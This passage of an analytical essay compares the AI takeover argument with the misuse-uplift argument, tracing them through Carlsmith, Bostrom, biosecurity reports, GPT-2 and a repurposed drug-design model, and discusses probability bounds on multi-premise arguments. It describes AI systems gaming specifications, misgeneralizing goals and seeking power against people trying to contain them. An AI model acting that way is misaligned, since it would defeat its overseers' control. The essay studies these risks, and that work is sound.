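# Why arguments about AI misuse persuaded people who reject AI takeover

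## The two arguments and what each assumes

People who think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe make two main arguments. The takeover argument is that AI systems may come to pursue goals of their own and take power from people. The misuse uplift argument is that AI lets malicious people do harm they could not otherwise do, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers, whatever goals the AI itself may have. The two often appear together. The British government's 2023 AI safety summit focused on "misuse" and "loss of control", as Hadshar (2023) notes in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. The South Korean internet company NAVER uses the same two headings in a statement that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes.

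Many policymakers and some researchers accept the misuse argument and reject the takeover argument. US Vice President JD Vance did both after a White House meeting with technology executives in late September 2026. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he said that many Americans think of Skynet, the computer network that turns machines against humanity in the *Terminator* films, when they think of AI, and that such a takeover was "just not gonna happen". He then named hacking as the most obvious harmful use of the leading models so far. The remarks IANS quoted do not include a reason for ruling out Skynet. Writing both arguments out as premises shows the several points at which someone could reject the takeover argument.

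### The takeover argument

A leading version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and sets a date of 2070. Without the date, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- T1 (capability). People build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
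- T2 (planning). Some of these systems make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals, and they can work out what power would do for those goals.
- T3 (misaligned goals). Some of the systems that people deploy have goals that differ from what people intended.
- T4 (power-seeking). Some of the systems with such goals seek power over people as a means to them.
- T5 (failure to stop them). People do not stop these systems, and humanity permanently loses power over its own future.

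Carlsmith treats the incentive to build such systems as a separate premise, but T1 and T2 include it here. His last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some philosophers deny even that, but the policy dispute does not depend on it.

Under T2, a system plans only if it uses plans to choose its own actions. A thermostat does not plan in Carlsmith's sense, and neither does a chatbot that just writes a business plan on request. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo does plan, but it lacks the other half of T2, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off.

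Hadshar describes two routes to misaligned goals. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers wrote down, which is not the one they meant. OpenAI once rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and collected more points that way. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it where keys were plentiful, it gathered keys and ignored the chests.

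T3 needs something much stronger than this. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The mismatch has to be large enough that the system would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

The usual support for T4 is the instrumental convergence thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, including power, because those things are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates this into claims of increasing strength. The first is that power helps with a wide range of goals. It does not follow that a wide range of agents would pursue power, since agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for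 it even with no risk of being caught. The takeover argument needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad holds that the leading arguments do not establish this. Carlsmith emphasizes power-seeking for a different reason. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist cleanup. Carlsmith thinks this failure could grow where others would not, because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it.

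If T5 holds, the result is loss of control. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define this as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say it requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The takeover argument describes one way to reach this outcome. Bengio and colleagues mention another that would begin as misuse, in which somebody deliberately instructs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it. They also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight is no longer meaningful, even if no machine seizes power.

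Some versions of the takeover argument assume more than T1 to T5. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one in which an AI repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds ours and can anticipate any attempt to stop it. Carlsmith puts less emphasis on rapid self-improvement, so a critic who refutes that assumption has refuted only one version of the argument.

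### The misuse uplift argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the misuse argument too, in prose. Broken into steps, it comes to four premises:

- M1 (motive). Some people want to do harm on a mass scale.
- M2 (missing ability). They lack the ability to do it, and this lack is what holds them back.
- M3 (uplift). AI supplies what they lack.
- M4 (defense). Defenses do not make up the difference.

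The misuse argument does not depend on what goals the AI has. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of an AI system for designing medicines, which researchers repurposed in 2022 to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. Such a system needs no general intelligence or plans of its own. Their other main example is a language model that guides a beginner through steps that used to require an expert. The chemistry system could expand the range of weapons a skilled group can make, while the language model could increase the number of people who can make one at all.

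Misuse can also consist of an AI following its instructions accurately, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, whereas the takeover argument is about systems that depart from what people intended. An AI agent that breaks into a network over many steps with little supervision may plan, but it is still pursuing the hacker's goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, classes malicious use as an "intentional" cause of risk and rogue AI as an "internal" one. It also lists competitive races and organizational accidents as separate causes, so the two arguments do not cover every catastrophic risk.

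None of the misuse argument's four premises mentions machine minds, so their assumptions are easy to miss.

Together, M1 and M2 require people who have the motive and most of the means, but are held back by missing knowledge or skill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which nearly everyone dies according to who, if anyone, intends the killing, and it lists states, institutions and individuals separately. The distinction matters here because the two premises trade off. A state with a weapons program may have the motive, but it already employs the experts. A lone attacker fits M2 much better, but may also be short of money, equipment and patience, and a chatbot's advice does not supply reagents. M2 can also be false for a given task. In the experiment described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in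 a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI were mostly successful in completing the laboratory protocol.

M3 depends on access. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and watch for abuse, but Bengio and colleagues write that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and a model that anyone can download runs outside its developer's control. M3 also depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere. If a search engine gives the same answer, the AI has added nothing. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. That claim is close to M3, but M1 and M4 still need separate arguments.

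Vance's own remarks cast doubt on M4. "The best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense," the Vice President said, according to IANS. Two weeks earlier, security experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) had similarly argued that established controls can largely manage the threat. So one can accept that AI helps hackers and still doubt that the world will be much worse off. Specialists discuss this in terms of the offense–defense balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. This balance may differ between biology and computer security.

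The two conclusions also differ in severity. M1 to M4 lead to mass harm, while T1 to T5 lead to the permanent end of human control over the future. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as a path to extinction as well, but an argument for that needs an extra premise explaining how survivors would lose every chance of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that any existential argument must include this step. Someone who worries about hacking, as Vance does, doesn't need to accept that premise.

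### What "uplift" measures

Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a harmful task with AI, compared with the same person without it. Organizations define the term differently. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The British government's AI Safety Institute reserves the word for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, without specifying a method. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another rather than to a gain in human ability.

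*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a formula, dividing performance with AI by performance alone:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

An uplift of 1 means AI made no difference, and an uplift of 5 means the person did five times as well. The ratio has no units, so one can compare a hacking task with a chemistry task. But it leaves out the absolute level of performance. Suppose performance is the chance of success. An attacker who goes from 1% to 5% has the same uplift as one who goes from 20% to 100%, though the second is far more worrying. The case that matters most to the misuse argument is the novice who could not do the task at all without AI. The denominator is then zero, and the ratio goes to infinity whether AI raises the novice's chance of success to one in a thousand or to nine in ten.

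The comparison also needs a baseline. Bengio and colleagues describe an uplift study as one that compares people with access to an AI system to people in a relevant baseline condition, such as internet access without AI. The measured uplift can shrink if the baseline changes from no tools to a search engine, or from a search engine to last year's model, even if the new model stays the same.

### Which premises are about minds

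| Premise | Mainly concerns | A doubter could say |
|---|---|---|
| T1 capability | Intelligence | Machines will not get that good, or not soon |
| T2 planning | Minds | They respond to requests and have no ends of their own |
| T3 misaligned goals | Minds, and how laboratories train them | Training gets the goals close enough |
| T4 power-seeking | Minds | Agents can find power useful without grabbing it |
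| T5 failure to stop them | People and institutions | Someone would notice and switch them off |
| M1 motive | People | Hardly anyone wants this |
| M2 missing ability | People and laboratories | They could do it already, or something else stops them |
| M3 uplift | A person using a tool | Other sources help just as much |
| M4 defense | Laboratories, networks, public health | Defenders gain as much as attackers |

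The division is imperfect. T5 concerns human institutions as much as M4 does, and T3 depends partly on commercial judgment, since in Carlsmith's version the dangerous systems are ones that look attractive enough to deploy. M3 is a claim about AI, but it concerns AI's effect on what a person can do, so researchers can test it by comparing how people perform with and without a model. They have no comparable experiment for how a system more capable than any that now exists would treat power. Terrorism analysts, microbiologists and network administrators can assess M1 to M4 with the knowledge they already have, but to assess T2 to T4 they need a view about what machine agents are like.

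### AGI and its skeptics

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Carlsmith found that some writers use "AGI" for a general ability to learn and others for a particular way of building systems, and that sometimes the term just means "the thing everyone else is talking about".

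An AGI skeptic may doubt that AGI is near, that current methods lead to it, or that the idea is coherent, and can hold one of these doubts without the others. A skeptic about timing may expect AGI in a century. A skeptic about method thinks that language models won't lead to AGI, however large they get, but may believe that another approach could succeed soon. A skeptic about the concept thinks that "general intelligence" does not name one thing that a machine could have more or less of, so asking when it will arrive makes little sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus held the first two doubts in 2023. His *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a phrase borrowed from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and did not treat rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility. Marcus was still alarmed about what criminals and terrorists might do with such models,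 because he thought that what mattered was "not intelligence but power", which often comes down to access.

How much an AGI skeptic must reject to avoid the takeover argument's conclusion depends on the version. Swoboda and colleagues say that the takeover scenario typically assumes AGI or something beyond it. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume AGI, and T1 requires only better-than-expert performance on some set of tasks that bring power. Someone who doubts the concept of AGI therefore can't quickly dismiss Carlsmith's version, which barely uses it. Doubts about when or how AGI could be built apply to his version more easily, since a person who thinks AGI is far off will usually think that machines able to outdo the best strategists and scientists are far off too.

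People can also reject the takeover argument without being AGI skeptics. Thorstad's main objection is to T4, and it would still apply if very capable machines arrived tomorrow. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She was rejecting T3 while granting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence could exist.

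None of these positions contradicts M1, M2 or M4, but skepticism about method can extend to M3. Someone who thinks language models are too unreliable to become AGI may also think them too unreliable to guide a beginner through a dangerous experiment, where one invented step can ruin weeks of work. However, a model can become reliable enough for that particular task even if language models never become AGI.

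## 2000–2022: Fear of dangerous knowledge before chatbots

The misuse argument grew out of arms control. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, partly because it was pioneering techniques that other countries could easily copy. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a committee of the National Academies, the main American scientific academies, lists this reason along with two others: such weapons were cheaper and simpler than nuclear ones, and no reliable defense was likely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the whole class of weapons. The fear that one group's discoveries will make attacks easier for others therefore dates back to at least 1969, although the feared attacker was then usually a government.

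### Knowledge as a weapon

Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the fear to individuals in his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. The essay also described the danger that intelligent robots would replace people, as the roboticist Hans Moravec expected. Joy thought such a robot might be possible by 2030, and that robots able to make improved copies of themselves would soon follow.

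Joy also feared what people might do with dangerous knowledge. He had been reading a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. The passage described humans becoming so dependent on machines that they could not switch them off, but it also reminded Joy of a novel in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a plague. "We’re lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote.

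Joy called this second danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had usually been large. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need no large facilities or rare materials, so small groups would be able to cause mass destruction. Self-replication added to the danger, because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading after it is released.

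Joy's second danger, unlike his first, mostly doesn't depend on what machines will be like, since a biologist with the right knowledge could cause a plague even if no computer ever became intelligent. AI doesn't teach the attacker anything in Joy's account, because he assumed the knowledge would be available.

His remedy also came from arms control. He judged defensive shields unachievable, or as dangerous as the threats themselves, so he proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were Nixon's decision and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The Register (2000) complained that "sensationalists" had seized on the Kaczynski passage about control of machines, when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

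The National Academies committee had a narrower problem. After somebody mailed anthrax to American targets in 2001, biologists faced possible restrictions on their work from Congress or the security agencies. The committee described a "dual use" dilemma, in which the same techniques can serve medicine and bioterrorism, and separated two risks. Somebody might steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, or published results and methods might help somebody create a new one. Existing American law dealt mainly with the first risk. The second is close to M3, except that the help comes from a journal article, whereas later writers worried about help from a chatbot.

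The committee proposed reviewing seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out. It wanted scientists and journals to police publication themselves, because it thought vague government categories of sensitive research would scare people away from work on defenses. It also asked for a national advisory board, which the government set up as the NSABB. The agenda for the board's June 2005 meeting included the swearing-in of members and the criteria for identifying risky research (NSABB, 2005). The Federation of American Scientists' training course *Module 1.0* calls the committee's work "the most influential document on post-9/11 biosecurity".

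None of this required a view about machine intelligence. Computers mattered to the committee mainly because they spread information. It wrote that instructions for genetic engineering were already easy to find on the internet, and that it was "futile" to imagine physically restricting access to pathogens as governments restrict fissionable material. This complicates later versions of the misuse argument. If the information was freely available in 2004, a lack of it was not what held back most would-be attackers, so AI would have to supply something else, such as the practical skill that papers leave out.

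Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the fear of dangerous knowledge in general terms. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. He argues that a government could not keep this secret for long, because employees would leak it and foreign scientists would rediscover it. Some people would then start destroying cities, even though hardly anyone wants to. He calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual"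 and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

This makes M1 much easier to accept, because it requires only that there are many people and that they vary a lot. Nobody has to name a terrorist group with both the wish and the plan. Bostrom also shows how M1 and M3 depend on the size of the harm. He imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they made one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but one successful team anywhere could kill billions if it made a pathogen that needed only a single release. Because a single attacker would be enough to cause the catastrophe with some technologies, he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

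Bostrom considered a general halt to technology unrealistic. He instead explored policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt, and described a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI software watches for suspicious behavior. He did not say this would be desirable overall. In his paper, AI is a tool of the police and a possible cause of war between states, and a race to build superintelligence appears only in a footnote. The easy-nukes scenario does not involve AI. Universal surveillance is itself a hard idea to accept, so Bostrom was probably not trying to offer a more palatable version of the takeover argument.

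An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, finds an arguable early version of the vulnerable world hypothesis in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb. Bostrom left open whether a black ball exists. A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, itself titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that nobody had produced a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers. It also raised the worry that extreme hypothetical cases are a bad basis for policy. The first objection is more damaging to the misuse argument, because people could measure a trend in what small groups can do.

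### Malicious use of ordinary AI

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying how attackers could use AI itself. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported on a 2017 Oxford workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which a person or organization meant to harm others. It left out accidents and races between developers, and described research on unintended harm from AI as a neighboring field.

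They expected three changes, unless defenders adapted:

- AI would expand existing threats. Spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personal message to trick a particular victim, takes skilled labor. If software does the research and the writing, more criminals can afford it, they can try it on more people, and they may not even need to speak the victim's language.
- AI would introduce new threats. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm. Defenders' own AI systems would also become targets, as when someone alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.
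- AI would change the typical character of attacks. Attackers used to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few. AI weakens that trade-off, so Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Brundage and colleagues assumed only that a system could do a particular task more cheaply than a person, and that copies of it could do the task many times over. Nearly all AI researchers in one survey expected machines to eventually surpass people at every task surveyed, but Brundage and colleagues largely left the implications of that out of their scope. They thought AI would matter for security "well before" then, much as it was already useful in business though it couldn't do most of anyone's job. An AGI skeptic could accept every step of this argument. M4 was less settled, because they did not resolve whether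 attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

Some of the same people promoted both arguments. Brundage and several coauthors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, as Bostrom did, and another coauthor worked for Open Philanthropy, which later published Carlsmith's case for the takeover argument. But other coauthors came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the security company Endgame. The two arguments also rest on different premises, so the overlap does not show that one is a disguise for the other.

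Brundage and colleagues also asked AI researchers to adopt practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, especially computer security. One suggestion was to assess the risks of some research before publishing it. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, and a year later the company tried something similar.

### Two public reactions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company published only a small version at first, saying people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

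Many machine-learning researchers ridiculed OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2. Headlines had called the model too dangerous to release, but its text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt and complained that it kept academics from studying the model. In August two graduate students published their own model of the same size, which made OpenAI's continued withholding look rather pointless. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

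That does not prove the caution was wrong, since a short delay did little harm and the company could not have known the outcome. But the replica supports the 2018 report's warning that others often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks. OpenAI also said it feared misuse by people and did not suggest that GPT-2 might act on its own, yet researchers still laughed. An argument can avoid every controversial claim about machine minds and still fail to persuade if the machine looks too weak to help anyone do serious harm.

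The second case is the medicine-design software that Swoboda and colleagues cite. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that Switzerland has run since 2014 to track how advances in chemistry and biology affect the weapons treaties. Its organizers asked a drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how someone might misuse its software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their coauthors wrote in 2022 that they had never considered this before. Their software proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. When they changed it to favor toxic molecules, it listed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included both known chemical weapons and new molecules.

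The software only proposed and ranked molecules by a standard that people chose. The experiment showed how easily a tool for designing medicines could serve the opposite purpose, as a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, notes. It did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested any of them. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins called the work "incredibly preliminary" and said that the team had not checked whether some of the molecules could be made at all. People emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused to share them.

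This time officials listened, and Ekins met with the White House science office, the CIA and the Defense and State Departments, WRAL TechWire reported. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper, which a King's researcher had coauthored, as a "wake-up call" for the industry. There was mockery too, but some of it was aimed at scientists for worrying too little. In *it's about ethics in drug discovery* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion, one commenter prescribed "remedial science fiction reading" for scientists who had never thought of the danger.

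Two cases are too few to say why the reactions differed. The audience in Switzerland already worked on treaties against chemical weapons, which are also much more frightening than spam. The chemists also had a concrete result to show, while OpenAI asked people to trust its judgment about a model they could not try.

Not everyone thought the chemists' result mattered. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" because the world already has enough of them. This is a good but limited objection about marginal risk. A group that wants a chemical weapon can already choose among known ones, and a longer list does not help it make or use any of them.

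## 2021–2022: Why fewer premises win wider agreement

Officials could act on the chemists' 2022 warning without an opinion on whether machines have goals. An argument with few doubtful premises supports its conclusion better than one with many, and more people are likely to accept the whole argument. The first advantage is a matter of logic, but the second depends on which beliefs people tend to hold together and whether they assess premises at all.

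### How doubt adds up

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Adding a premise can never raise this minimum, and adding an uncertain one usually lowers it.

The American philosopher Ernest Adams studied by how much. Call the uncertainty of a statement one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties:

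U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

Another philosopher, Patrick Suppes, had first proved this in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) explains it with a matchbox. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lie lengthwise in a box of length 1, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. Doubts of 0.1 and 0.2 about the premises therefore allow a doubt of at most 0.3 about the conclusion.

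Three premises at 95% each guarantee a conclusion at least 85% probable, whether or not the premises are related, and six guarantee only 70%. With enough premises, the guarantee disappears. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but it is false that they will all lose.

An unnecessary premise weakens the guarantee for no benefit. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, an argument has four premises whose uncertainties add up to 9/11. One premise is unnecessary, and removing it lowers the total to 5/11. The guarantee for the takeover argument improves in the same way if the argument leaves out rapid self-improvement, which Carlsmith's version does not need.

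### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of his six premises holds by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones do.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
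| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. Adams's bound gives the same figure as a floor if each premise takes the form "if all the earlier claims hold, this one does too". Such a premise is false only when the earlier claims hold and the new one fails, so its uncertainty is the drop from one row of the right-hand column to the next, starting from 100%. The six drops add up to 94.9%, which leaves 5.1%.

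Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Trying low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% would be enough to double the original 5%, but granting premise 1 outright would raise it only to about 8%.

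In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying the future of the human species. He gave no deadline or list of premises for that figure, so it is not a straightforward update of the 2021 estimate.

An appendix to the 2021 report also compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Merging premises does not make the conclusion more likely, because the merged premise is as doubtful as the original premises combined. To raise the minimum probability that the argument supports, a writer has to drop an assumption or replace it with a more probable one.

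### Counting people

Carlsmith's figures describe one person's doubts, but political support depends on how many people accept the whole argument. If 80% of an audience accepts each premise independently of the others, 51% accept all of a three-premise argument (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and only 26% accept all of a six-premise one.

But people's beliefs are rarely independent. If the same 80% of the audience accept every premise, the six-premise argument loses no more people than a one-premise argument would. At the other extreme, each premise puts off a different 20%, so three premises leave 40% of the audience and five leave no one. Adams's bound sets these limits, since it applies to shares of an audience as well as to probabilities.

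Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's draft gave probabilities for all six premises. They tended to accept or doubt the premises together, although nine selected reviewers can't represent a wider public. If giving a premise at least even odds counts as accepting it, between six and nine of them accepted each premise. Had their judgments of the premises been independent, about two reviewers would have accepted all six, but four did. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to 65%. Thorstad's was the lowest, mainly because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%.

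A larger survey found something similar. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a badly behaved system, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

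Someone in the "tool" cluster rejects the takeover argument at T2, so T3 and T4 hardly arise. The number of further premises about minds makes no difference to this person, so removing one or two would not persuade them. The misuse argument can persuade the same person because it treats AI as a tool.

Premise economy means resting a conclusion on few assumptions, each widely accepted. In this case, the wide acceptance matters more than the small number. The misuse argument has four premises as set out earlier and the takeover argument has five, but anyone could divide either more finely. If 90% of people accepted each premise, independently of the others, 66% would accept all four and 59% would accept all five. If only 60% accepted each premise, 8% would accept all five.

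### Other routes to the same conclusion

A conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails, so a floor of 5% does not make the conclusion 95% likely to be false. Carlsmith says this of his own estimate. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive, or systems that lack some of the properties in premise 1 might still seek power. He thought these possibilities might add a percentage point or two to his estimate. He also left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his figure excludes misuse.

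Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic advocates of the takeover argument, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages is a bad method in general. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

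Yudkowsky identifies three problems:

- A forecaster has to estimate each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. This is hard to do in imagination. Watching Trump win four stages changes one's opinion of Trump far more than supposing it does.
- There may be several ways to reach the outcome, so some of the stages may be optional.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. If they give 60% or 70% to stages that deserve 98%, a long enough list will make anything look unlikely, and a motivated skeptic will be tempted to lengthen it.

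Jeff Kaufman, one target of this criticism, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had multiplied the probabilities of successive stages to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. He pointed out that his estimate for each stage already assumed the earlier stages had succeeded, and that cryonics had only one main route to success. Businesses use the same method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and Kaufman says these predictions do much better than guessing the final rate directly.

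Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier premises, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate them well. Carlsmith knew of the objection and restated his argument in several ways to test for it, but he wrote every version with the same answer in mind.

The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland criticized Carlsmith for listing the steps to catastrophe instead of asking what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Lifland thought this pushed estimates down. If safety also requires a series of things to go right, multiplying their probabilities makes safety look improbable. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the corresponding error with alternatives. Somebody who lists ten mutually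 exclusive routes to disaster and gives each only a 5% chance has reached a total of 50%.

These objections also apply to the misuse argument, though less obviously. Carlsmith warns that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide how many things have to be true at once. M3 is the premise that AI supplies what attackers lack. For a biological weapon, that could mean help with choosing an agent, obtaining materials, completing the laboratory work and producing enough of the result, and failure at any of these steps might end the attempt. M3 looks simple because it combines all of them in one sentence. An expert who considers each step may be much less confident in M3 than a politician who hears only the short version.

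### When more detail is more convincing

Adding details to a story can never make it more probable. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the example that Kamala Harris becoming president after Joe Biden's removal from office could never have been more likely than Harris becoming president at all.

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and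 suspension together. The longer story seemed more likely because the invasion gave people a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

This is a problem for the view that the misuse argument succeeded because it has fewer premises. Extra premises make an argument logically weaker, but they may make it more persuasive if they read as steps in a story. A detailed account of an AI company losing control of its system month by month might convince more people than a bare list of T1 to T5. The misuse argument also has a story, about an embittered loner and a chatbot. That story is short and has a familiar kind of villain, which may have helped the argument persuade people who gave no thought to how many premises it had.

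### What weaker premises can support

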